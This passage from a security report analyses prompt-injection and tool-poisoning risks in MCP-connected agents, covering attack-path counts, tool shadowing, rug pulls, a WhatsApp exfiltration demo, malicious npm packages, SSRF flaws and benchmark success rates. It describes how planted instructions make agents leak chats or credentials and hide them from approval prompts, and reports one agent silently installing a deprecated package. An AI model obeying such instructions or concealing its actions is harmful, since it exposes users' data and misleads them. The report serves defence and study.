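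A new connection therefore does not always increase the immediate risk. The company could connect ten more read-only databases to the agent in the first row and still have no attack path, provided that no outsider can write to them. But those databases would increase the loss from any attack path the company opens later. A new connection can even reduce risk if it replaces something with broader access. For example, a calendar server that can only read events is a safer way to check a diary than a browser logged in to the user's whole account.

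The last column of the table covers attacks that need no private data, such as planted instructions that make an agent delete files or run malware. LayerX's calendar attack worked like this, as did the websites that asked agents for cryptocurrency. These attacks need only outside text and an outward action, so there are *u × x* possible paths.

Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, recommends Tim Kellogg's proposal for labelling tools. Kellogg marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and he configures the agent to avoid mixing the two. The scheme is stricter than the trifecta, because under it an agent shouldn't both read web pages and delete files, even if it can't read any secrets. The Rule of Two, another guideline for designing agents, also limits which properties an agent may combine.

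### What the count leaves out

The number of paths doesn't measure the probability of an attack. Going from 8 paths to 27 doesn't make an attack 3.4 times as likely, because every path requires the injection to work on the same model, and the same approval prompt may cover all of them. Because an attacker needs only one path, going from 0 to 1 usually matters more than any later increase.

The number of paths also doesn't measure severity. One path from a web page to the payroll records is worse than twenty paths to old lunch menus. The count is an upper limit, because some combinations are useless to an attacker. For example, a simple web-fetching tool can leak data in the web address it requests, but it can change very little, so the single path for harmful changes in the second row is a high estimate.

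The count also depends on how tools are grouped into servers. If a developer put the database, web, mail and repository tools into one server, *u*, *s* and *x* would each be 1 and the count would fall from 27 to 1, although the agent could do the same things. Splitting a server into several would raise the count without letting the agent do anything new. Counting tools instead of servers would avoid some of this, but then a server with three ways to search a mailbox would look worse than a server with one.

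The possible damage also depends on a server's settings. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which would have stopped the pull request in the Pacman attack. In this mode, the repository in the table would add no outward action, and the totals would be 18 paths for stealing data and 6 for harmful changes. According to Model Context Protocol, about 17% of users enable read-only mode.

The count still helps decide whether a planned connection adds a missing property, but it is a poor way to compare two companies.

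### Services behind the server

The host has a list of the tools a server offers, but not of the other services the server calls to run them. The agent can therefore read from or act on a service that isn't in its list of connections (transitive reach). *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), an analysis of how data moves through MCP servers, lists third-party web interfaces, public repositories and remote databases among the sources an attacker could control. Text from any of them can pass through a server that isn't malicious and influence the model's next tool call.

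The software vendor Tessl gives an example from the security company Zenity Labs. A developer connects Cursor to Jira, where the team tracks its work. The company's systems copy customer requests from a public support page into Jira. Anyone who can fill in the support form can therefore write text that the coding agent will read, though the developer probably thinks of Jira as internal.

The customer database in the table would have the same problem if the company copied support messages into it, as in the Supabase demonstration. It would then supply outside text as well as private data, so the final row would have four sources of outside text, giving 36 paths for stealing data and 12 for harmful changes. Someone in another department could cause this by linking the support form to the database, without anyone adding a connection to the agent or changing its permissions, so the labels can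 become outdated.

A connection to another agent can extend an injection's reach further. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a coding agent that connects to a database agent through MCP and hands tasks to it. The coding agent's host shows one connection, but an injected instruction that reaches the coding agent could lead to anything the database agent will do for it. Gaire and colleagues warn that one compromised endpoint can affect a series of dependent agents and services. They base this warning on the papers they surveyed, not on a count of such incidents.

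Loading tool descriptions on demand doesn't remove the added risk. It keeps unused descriptions out of the model's context, which a user could easily mistake for a limit on what the model can do. The server is still available, its credential still works, and the model can still look up the tool. If an attacker plants an instruction to send an email, the model can search for a mail tool, load its description and propose the call.

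The extra step may cause some clumsy attacks to fail, but the agent keeps all of its authority. Code outside the model would limit that authority if the host chose the tools before the agent read any outside text and blocked any more from loading afterwards. Otherwise, to limit it, the operator has to remove the server or give it a weaker credential.

### A census of tools

In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), first released as *Mind Your Server*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues examined how common these properties are in the servers people can install. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and a list on GitHub. They included only servers that a user can start with a standard package command, so the sample leaves out many remote servers.

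The researchers used a language model to classify tools, based on their descriptions and parameters, by whether they could fetch outside text, read private data or send text out. Three human reviewers checked the classifications and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage produced 5,666 candidate tools. The researchers then used software to operate a real host, Cursor, and prompt it to use each candidate. Where possible, they planted test data to show whether the tool did what its description implied.

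Of the tools examined, 1,062 (8.7%) were confirmed to have at least one of three abilities. Of these, 487 could fetch outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only 19 tools had more than one of these abilities, including 2 that had all three. A tool that can run any command, for example, can download a page, read a local file and upload it. The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, only 2 of which had all three abilities.

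These numbers are probably too low, because the researchers could confirm only the tools they could run. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers couldn't easily get, for instance because the service required a credit card or a company account. Others needed complicated supporting software or didn't run reliably. A paying customer might still be able to use tools that the researchers couldn't run.

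The researchers found a source of outside text in only 3 of 54 communication and email servers, although reading incoming messages is an obvious use for such a server. Some of the 54 may only send messages, but 3 still seems very low. The 5,666 candidates, or 46% of all tools, better reflect the abilities listed in the tools' descriptions, although the model included some by mistake. The true share of tools with at least one property probably lies between the two figures.

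Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the tools work together. They built ten chains, each with one tool to fetch a planted instruction, one to read private data and one to send it out. Nine chains combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used Microsoft 365 mail for all three steps. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor with its default model choice and no human approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once.

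In those trials, 36 of 100 attempts succeeded, but the success rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the chain, even though each chain counts as one path. The chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email worked 8 times out of 10, while another worked only once. The one that never worked scraped a web page, read work plans and tried to publish them as the name of a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains work better when the tools have related functions. This makes sense, because a model is less likely to treat naming a music folder as part of the job. The results also depended on the model. When the researchers tried seven models on a single chain, every attempt failed on two of them.

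The supply of tools that can act seems to be growing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that directly change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage. Not all of these changes are dangerous, but the *x* in the calculation is likely to be higher for newer setups.

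### Finding dangerous combinations in advance

Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of the security company Snyk, proposed toxic flow analysis, a method for finding attack paths before anyone uses the agent. The software builds a graph of the order in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then looks for sequences that would cause a security violation and scores them. It can also use records of what an agent did.

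Most combinations of tools don't need a separate check, although the company argues that one must consider them all because an agent may use any of them. Twenty tools have more than a million combinations, but if a set contains an attack path, every larger set that includes those tools contains it too. A reviewer with accurate labels can therefore look for one source of outside text, one source of private data and one way to send data out, though labeling the tools accurately is harder than this search.

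Invariant released an early version of toxic flow analysis in its own scanner but gave no accuracy figures, so it's hard to say how many dangerous flows the scanner misses or how many harmless ones it reports. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) still describes the method as a primary technique for examining agents. The consultancy lists it under "Assess", which means it recommends exploring the method, so the listing isn't evidence that the method works.

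An MCP server can attach hints to a tool that indicate whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether it interacts with the outside world, but none of these hints identifies private data. As of March 2026, GitHub and OpenAI had drafted a proposal for labels on trust and sensitivity. Many servers leave out the existing hints, and a dishonest server can supply false ones, so MCP instructs hosts not to trust hints from servers they don't trust.

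A tool's description might be enough to work out at least one of the labels. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, tested whether software could tell from a tool's name, description and parameters that it would bring an attacker's text into the model's context. This would be useful for servers that outsiders can't inspect. They counted 18,770 active servers in the official registry, of which 3,007 (16%) offered a remote address but neither a package nor a link to source code.

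The study covered a random sample of 20 popular servers and up to 10 tools from each, 177 in all. A language model, GPT-5.4, produced guesses about where each tool's data came from and how the tool might process it. Ordinary code combined these guesses into possible data flows. The model then assessed whether an outsider could control the text, whether it would arrive mostly intact, whether the output could express an instruction and whether the server would filter it. The analysis cost an average of $1.65 per server.

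The software flagged 143 tools. Researchers separately built working tests and confirmed that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable, meaning that an attacker's text could reach the model in a usable form, whether or not the model obeyed it. The software had found 94 of those 95, while a simpler agent that used the same model found 81. Most of the tools the simpler agent missed were in workplace services such as GitHub and Slack. For example, it treated merging a pull request as a trusted operation and overlooked that the tool returns the pull request's title, which a stranger may have written.

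Finding 94 of 95 is limited evidence of the software's accuracy, because it flagged 81% of all the tools. Flagging every tool would have found all 95. The results don't give a false-positive rate, because the other 82 tools include some that the researchers couldn't safely or ethically test. Their inspection of the source code gives a better idea of the false alarms. They judged the software's attack scenario implausible for 35 of the 143 flagged tools, usually because the tool returned only an identifier or a status code and happened to discard the attacker's text.

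The inspection also showed that 132 of the 143 tools did nothing to filter outside text. A cautious operator could therefore treat any tool that returns free text from elsewhere as a source of outside text, and would usually be right. But Zhang and colleagues examined each tool alone, so their method fills in only the *u* column of the table, and someone still has to work out what the agent could do with the text.

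### Where does the 92% figure come from?

The best-known figures on added connections come from Pynt, a company that sells security software for web interfaces, which claims that the risk is 9% with one MCP server, 36% with two, 52% with three and 92% with ten. Pynt did not measure the probability of exploitation, although its press release, Pynt (2025), calls the 9% an "exploitation risk" and VentureBeat reported that ten servers create "a 92% probability of exploitation".

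In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef explains that Pynt checked whether each of 281 popular setups had a sensitive capability, such as running code, writing to disk or calling a powerful web interface, and whether it processed input from an untrusted source. Pynt says 72% had a sensitive capability and 13% accepted input that an attacker could control. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an independent summary, 9% had both. The summary also gives a risk figure of 71% for five servers and notes that Yosef didn't disclose how he calculated the risk for several servers.

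If each server carried an independent 9% risk, the risk for ten servers would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. That is well below 92%, but it leaves out the danger Pynt had in mind, because one server can supply the attacker's text and another the sensitive capability. A better calculation is the probability that ten randomly chosen servers include at least one of each. If the 13% of servers that take untrusted input and the 72% with sensitive capabilities both include the 9% that do both, that probability is 75%. It can't be higher, because a quarter of such sets would contain no source of untrusted input.

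A different reading reproduces Pynt's figures exactly. Suppose that 13% of servers have only untrusted input, 72% have only a sensitive capability, 9% have both and the remaining 6% have neither. For *n* servers drawn at random, the chance of having both properties somewhere in the set is:

1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

Here 0.78ⁿ is the chance that no server takes untrusted input, and 0.19ⁿ is the chance that none has a sensitive capability. Both terms include the case where no server has either property, so the formula adds back the chance of that case, 0.06ⁿ.

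| Servers | Independent 9% risks | Random draws, overlap included in 13% and 72% | Random draws, overlap separate | Pynt's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 92% | 92% |

Five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so this is very likely the calculation behind the claim. Either Pynt's published descriptions of the 13% and the 72% are imprecise, or the company counted the overlap twice, in which case the figure for ten servers should be 75%.

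In either case, the 92% is the chance that ten randomly chosen servers include the ingredients for an attack. It doesn't account for whether an attacker plants anything, the model obeys or a user refuses the call. Pynt's working attacks, including one in which a Slack message led to commands running on a computer, show that some combinations are dangerous but don't support the percentages. In *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), attack success rose from 47.8% with one server to 78.3% with five, though the attacker controlled one of the servers in those tests.

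People also don't choose servers at random. A developer might connect a repository, an error tracker and a shell, which together are far more dangerous than a typical random selection. An analyst might connect ten internal databases and have no attack path. To estimate how many real setups contain a complete path, researchers would need to know which servers people use together. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of 9,200 declarations of MCP servers in software projects, could help with this, but it leaves the question of which servers appear together to future research.

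## What if the connected server is malicious or has a flaw?

In the attacks on GitHub and Supabase users, legitimate servers accurately returned text that a stranger had written. The developer of a malicious server can do more than that stranger, by giving the model instructions before anyone uses the server and by running ordinary malicious code that never enters the model's context. An honest developer can cause similar damage with a programming mistake.

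### Instructions in a tool's description

A server's author writes its tool descriptions and can hide instructions to the model in them. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this "tool poisoning". The instructions can also be in a tool's name or parameter definitions, and users rarely look at any of these.

Approval prompts come too late to stop a malicious tool description. MCP's safety principles require the user's consent before a tool runs, on the assumption that a tool does harm only when the model calls it. But Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a description can affect the model as soon as the host loads it. The security company wrote a description that falsely claimed the user's operating system needs a special prefix on every command. The prefix actually let every account on the machine read and change the user's files. Claude Desktop and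 the other hosts the company tested added the prefix while using other servers' tools. A user might still notice the odd prefix, but people often ask an assistant for help with commands they don't know well.

A poisoned tool can steal data directly when the model calls it. The tool in Invariant's example adds two numbers, but it also has a text parameter, and its description contains an instruction to fill that parameter with the user's private login key and the contents of Cursor's MCP configuration file. That file often contains credentials for other servers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call but didn't show the key.

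In tool shadowing, a tool description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a legitimate email server and a malicious one whose only tool added numbers. The addition tool's description contained an instruction about sending email, and Cursor sent every message to the attacker, even when the user specified a different recipient. The attack did not require the model to call the addition tool.

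A name collision occurs when two servers offer tools with the same name, such as `send_email`, and the host or model uses the wrong one. This can happen by accident, and an attacker who does it deliberately doesn't need to put any instructions in the tool's description. A host can prevent mix-ups in its own routing by adding the server's name to each tool's name, although the model may still choose the wrong tool. Package names can also be confused. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a package called `mcp-server-github` that imitated the official `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github` and sent out details of the user's machine when installed.

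A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. This helps an attacker get a poisoned or shadowing description past a user who checked the first version. An attacker can also avoid notice by including a trigger in the description. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the description instructs the model to wait until the user types a common phrase, such as "thank you", and then forward the whole conversation. Someone who tested the server without typing the phrase would see nothing wrong.

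### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that combines shadowing with a change made after the user's approval. A user has connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server that can list chats and send messages. The user then adds a second server, controlled by the researchers, whose only tool returns a random fact of the day. The user reads the tool's description, finds nothing suspicious and approves the tool.

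The second server gives that description only the first time it starts. On the next launch it supplies a new one about WhatsApp, which the host loads without asking the user again. The new description contains a false claim that messages must pass through a proxy, and instructions to replace the recipient with the attacker's number, add the results of any earlier call that listed the user's chats, and not tell the user.

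When the user later asks the agent to send someone a message, the model proposes a call to the legitimate WhatsApp server that would send the stolen chats to the attacker's number. The server sends them because the user's account can message anyone. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't protect the chats, because the attacker is the recipient.

The model never calls the fact-of-the-day tool. The malicious server only supplies text, so sandboxing it would make no difference. The user would see calls only to the WhatsApp server.

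Cursor asked for confirmation before sending, but the prompt showed a bare phone number and a message that appeared to be just "Hi". The model had put a long row of spaces before the stolen chats, which hid them unless the user scrolled right. An attentive user had a fair chance of stopping the Pacman attack, but here the only visible clue was an unfamiliar number. Invariant describes the result as the theft of the user's entire chat history. That slightly overstates it, because the instruction copies only what an earlier call had loaded into the context.

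In a second experiment, Invariant Labs removed the malicious server and sent the target an ordinary WhatsApp message with similar instructions. This failed until the researchers made their text look like the end of a chat record, and then Cursor leaked the user's contacts. They suggest that developers may have trained models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context. Two experiments on one host can't establish this explanation, but it is plausible, because models need to follow descriptions to use tools. If it is right, an attacker who controls a server has an advantage over one who can only send a message.

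### Do hosts check the descriptions?

A host could inspect tool descriptions before giving them to the model. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how seven hosts, which they call clients, handled poisoned descriptions. They first listed 57 threats to hosts, models, servers, data stores and authorization servers, and scored them on criteria such as damage and ease of attack. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50. They acknowledge that the scores are subjective, so their November 2025 tests are more informative.

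For each test, the researchers connected a host to a malicious local server and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. One tool description contained instructions to read secret files and pass on their contents. Another was meant to make a logging tool run before every other tool and record the user's prompts. The third was meant to create a link with a hidden destination, and the fourth to download and run a script.

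| Host | Read secret files | Log tool use | Create a deceptive link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
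| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

The attack failed in 16 of the 28 tests, partly worked in 7 and fully succeeded in 5, of which 4 were in Cursor. For Claude Desktop, "partly worked" meant only that the logging tool was still available if the user asked for it, but didn't run automatically.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the hosts. Huang and colleagues claim to show that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but the hosts didn't all run the same model. Cursor used its default selection of several models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute many of the failed attacks to the model's refusal. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test only because they run in a text terminal. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script "when explicitly instructed", so it's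 unclear how much the poisoned description contributed. The table also gives single verdicts instead of success rates, and the versions tested are now a year old.

Five of the seven hosts accepted tool descriptions without any automatic check, and the other two checked them only partially. Users of most of these hosts therefore relied on the model to detect an attack.

It isn't clear how common poisoned descriptions are. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. Probably not all of those servers are malicious, since an honest author might also write a pushy description to get a model to use their tool.

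### Malicious packages

A malicious server can also steal data without influencing the model. The best-known case is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. It let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. The security company Koi reports that the package's developer copied the code of Postmark's own server and published it under the same name, and that fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version's release to 17 September 2025.

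In the attack, the model proposed the right email to the right person, and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. A confirmation prompt would have shown nothing wrong. Because the attack involved no prompt injection, just as much mail would have leaked if the model had ignored every planted instruction.

Koi estimates that the package leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that one in five represented an organisation using the package, and guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package's removal, only slightly more than Koi's figure for one week, and some of those were probably automated. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, admits that its numbers are guesswork. Postmark confirmed that somebody had impersonated it and said it hadn't published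 its own server on npm before the incident. The developer deleted the package, but this didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

Attackers have since used impersonation on a much larger scale. The security company Island found more than 800 GitHub repositories that posed as MCP servers or AI skills, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. These repositories appeared over 600 times in public catalogues, so a listing is little evidence that anyone has checked a server. The security company Straiker describes how attackers got a copy of a server for the Oura health ring into a catalogue. They listed fake accounts as contributors, left out the original author, and submitted the copy to legitimate registries.

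The user doesn't always choose to install the server. In February 2026, a worm called SANDWORM_MODE spread through 19 npm packages with names resembling popular ones, according to SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*. The worm also registered a malicious MCP server in coding assistants such as Cursor (Raj, 2026, *SANDWORM_MODE*).

Choosing a genuine package doesn't always help either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that in September 2026 someone used the account of a legitimate server's maintainer for 105 minutes. A malicious version of the server, dforge-mcp, was the latest release for just under 36 minutes. It had a valid provenance record, which proves where a package was built but not that its code is safe. The security company CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organisation.

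The most recent case has stronger signs of real losses. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) covers research by the security company Apiiro into servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency traders. One of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make on GitHub. When the user copies a wallet address, the malware replaces it with one of the attackers' own. Those addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November. Some of this may have come from an earlier campaign with the same malware, and Apiiro published no count of victims.

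In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent's first tool call. Starting a local server means running its author's program with the user's permissions, so approving each tool call afterwards doesn't help.

Agents sometimes choose the server package themselves. Help Net Security reports that Glow Labs studied coding sessions in which agents installed or suggested deprecated MCP servers. In 98% of them, the agent seemed to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. One agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. The sample contains only sessions with a deprecated server, so the 98% doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. Developers have downloaded these packages over 17.3 million times since July 2025. Honest developers wrote these old servers, but nobody will repair the flaws in them.

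### Ordinary flaws in honest servers

Outside text can influence the parameters the model puts in a tool call. If the server checks each value, an injected instruction can at most misuse the tool for something it was designed to do. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to do things the user never agreed to. The flaws in Anthropic's Git server, for example, let an attacker overwrite files through a parameter meant for comparing versions. A server that pastes a parameter into a command line may let an attacker run their own commands.

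Tools that fetch web pages or call other services are prone to server-side request forgery, which also appeared in the tests of relays between agents. An attacker plants an address in outside text, and the model passes it to the tool. The server then sends a request to that address from inside the company's network, where it can reach systems that the firewall hides from the attacker. Many cloud systems have an internal address that provides temporary credentials to programs on the machine, so a single request can be very damaging.

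Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each fixed this flaw in an MCP server. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who ran the relay tests, reported all five. He says five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

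Google's case is the best documented, because the company published an advisory. Its server for connecting agents to databases didn't check which machine a request would reach, so a specially written path could redirect the request to an internal system. The flaw has a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix lets operators list the network addresses that the server may or may not contact. It also protects against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the machine a domain name points to after the server has checked the name.

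Most public information about the other cases comes from Mohiuddin's own account. He says JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content, one that accepted only approved domains and one that fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. The five fixes are consistent with this, but Stanciuc doesn't report how many servers he tested without finding the flaw. Web services had this flaw long before MCP, and the Amazon project uses the protocol without it. MCP probably makes the mistake more common by encouraging developers to build tools that accept an address from a model, but five cases aren't enough to estimate how much more common.

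An attacker doesn't always need an injection to exploit these flaws either. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains that an MCP server offered by a website is a web interface, and any program can send it requests. If the server is open to the public, an attacker can submit the internal address directly. Prompt injection matters when only the victim's agent can reach the server.

A local server can have the same problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* describes a WhatsApp server that accepted commands without a password from any program running under the user's account. Through the server, such a program could send messages as the user and read the user's files. Sending messages was the more serious risk, because the program could probably read the files without it.

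The July 2026 version of MCP replaced sessions with identifiers that server developers also need to check. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that if these identifiers are easy to guess, an attacker could take over another user's task. The MCP specification advises developers to verify what the client sends back but doesn't provide a standard way to do it. Since some of these identifiers pass through the model's context, outside text could also cause the model to submit a different one. The server therefore has to check that the identifier belongs to the user making the request.

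### MCP Apps and sampling

MCP Apps are interactive panels, such as forms and dashboards, that a server supplies and the host displays to the user. They let an attacker target the user as well as the model. Zavodchik and colleagues at the web security company Akamai describe how an attacker could use a tool to store a malicious script in a record. If the server later includes that record in a panel without cleaning it, the script runs when another user opens the panel.

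The host must display panels in a sandbox, which should prevent the script from taking over the agent. But the script could still show a fake password form, read any data in the panel and send it to the attacker. A malicious server wouldn't need the script, since it could supply the fake form itself. Users may be less careful with a form inside Claude than with the same form on an unknown website.

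Sampling lets a server send the host a prompt for the model and receive the output, so the server's developer doesn't have to pay for a model. But a malicious server could use it to run up the user's bill, or to ask the model about the conversation if the host includes that in the context. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates sampling. Zavodchik and colleagues report a 12-month deprecation window for some older features, so hosts may keep supporting sampling until at least July 2027.

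Removing sampling will stop servers from requesting model output directly. The new version also limits when servers can send unexpected prompts to the user. Neither change prevents tool poisoning, because a malicious server can still put instructions in its tool descriptions and results.

### The dispute over starting local servers

To start a local server, a host runs a command from its configuration. On 15 April 2026, OX Security claimed in a report that the way MCP's official development kits do this is a critical flaw. If somebody supplies a different command, the kit runs that instead. The kit may then return an error because no MCP server has started, but the command has already run.

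OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users enter the command for a custom server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX first suspected a library from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original code. OX says it ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers.

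This attack doesn't always need prompt injection. In GPT Researcher, an attacker could type the command into a settings field, with no model involved. Injection could also work if an agent can edit its host's configuration, because outside text could then lead the agent to add a malicious command.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX's estimates of the exposure: more than 200 open-source projects, 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could take over, because an application may use the same kit but start only servers chosen by its developer, which gives an outsider nowhere to enter a command. The six live services are better evidence that the danger is real, but they don't show that it is widespread.

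Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour expected and said that developers were responsible for sanitizing input, meaning checking or restricting the command before passing it to the kit. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying "we do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this way of starting servers. OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix the problem.

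If Anthropic is right, the vulnerabilities are in the applications that let strangers choose the command, and each needs its own repair. That work has already begun. OX made more than 30 reports to developers, which led to at least ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) rated high or critical. Anthropic has a good argument for placing the fault in the applications, because the function exists to run programs and has no information about which ones the operator wants. Its point about approval is much weaker. It makes sense for someone editing a file on their own computer, but on a website the command may come from a stranger, without the approval of the machine's operator.

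If OX is right, a safer default in the official kits would protect many applications, including those whose developers don't know about the problem. But a list of permitted programs wouldn't be enough. Many legitimate servers start through npx, which can download and run almost any npm package, so if npx were permitted, an attacker could use it to run a malicious one. The kits would have to restrict the whole command, perhaps to servers the operator had approved. This would inconvenience developers who want users to add servers freely, though they are also the most exposed to the attack.

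## How often do injected instructions succeed?

Researchers needed only one successful attack to show that instructions in a bug report or a calendar event could take over an agent. Other researchers run hundreds of attacks to measure how often they work. Their success rates range from 0% to 100%, so a single figure means little without the model, the attack and the host that produced it.

Expected loss depends only partly on these rates. They estimate the chance that an agent follows an injection it has already encountered, and sometimes the chance that a safeguard then blocks the action. They don't measure how often agents encounter injections in ordinary use.

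### What a test measures

A typical test case combines a user's task, a set of tools and an instruction planted in something a tool returns. For example, the user might ask for a summary of today's email, and one of the messages might contain an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Researchers run the agent and score separately whether it carried out the attacker's instruction and whether it finished the user's task. They need the second score because an agent that refused to do anything would resist every attack. AgentDojo (2024), an early benchmark with 629 security cases, scored agents this way, and later studies have reused its cases.

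Definitions of success vary. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls a specific function with the correct arguments. Under a looser definition, an attack could also count if the model only wrote that it would send money.

Success rates usually don't measure whether the user could notice the attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) separates attacks after which the agent returns a normal answer from those after which it mentions what it did. The agents that returned a normal answer had gone back to the user's task after the attack, while the others had stopped there. The researchers then designed an attack that steers the agent back to the task, so an attacker may be able to make a normal answer more likely.

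The attacker's persistence matters even more. *IterInject* (2026) ran 248 cases on each of four models and revised each attack in response to the model's behaviour. The original attacks succeeded in only 19 of the 992 cases (2%), so a test that stopped there would have made the models look very safe. With revisions, the total rose to 635 (64%), and successful attacks needed about three versions on average.

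### Does MCP itself make attacks more successful?

*Breaking the Protocol* compared tools accessed through MCP servers with the same tools called directly as functions. Of its 847 cases, 710 came from two older benchmarks and 137 were new. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. The attacker could control one server or plant content that a server would retrieve, but couldn't change the model or the host.

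| Type of attack | Direct calls | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| From one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, MCP raises attack success by "23–41%". These figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest difference in the table, 16.6 points. The relative increases are much larger, and the overall rate doubled.

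The baseline seems fair as described, because the researchers kept the injected text, the tools' behaviour and the prompting the same, and added delays to the direct calls to match MCP's speed. But these controls make the result hard to explain. A model receives text and has no access to the messages between client and server, so if the text was the same in both conditions, the model should have behaved in much the same way. The paper attributes the result to missing features such as message authentication, but signing a message wouldn't change the text the model receives.

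Something visible to the model probably differed, such as the tool descriptions or where the host put the results, but the paper doesn't identify it. It also doesn't explain what an attack "from one server to another" consisted of when there were no servers, although this row has the largest difference. A second comparison in the paper puts the increase at only 7 to 15 points, but its baseline is published scores from other studies, which tested other models. The paper also says it analysed version 1.0 of the specification, though MCP names its versions by date.

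The study is reasonable evidence that these older models often followed injected instructions, but weak evidence that MCP was the cause. A company shouldn't expect to halve its risk by replacing its MCP servers with hand-written code.

### Tests on a working agent

Most benchmarks simulate the mailbox and the web. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) instead installed an agent called OpenClaw on a real server. OpenClaw can run commands and use a person's accounts. The researchers gave it test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker's goals included transferring the cryptocurrency, turning off the firewall and forwarding a summary of the inbox. A language model judged the results, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

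Five models were tested on the same 169 cases. The published rates include 15 attacks through group chats, all of which succeeded on every model. The last column gives the rates without those attacks.

| Model | All 169 cases | 154 cases without group chats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 22.7% |

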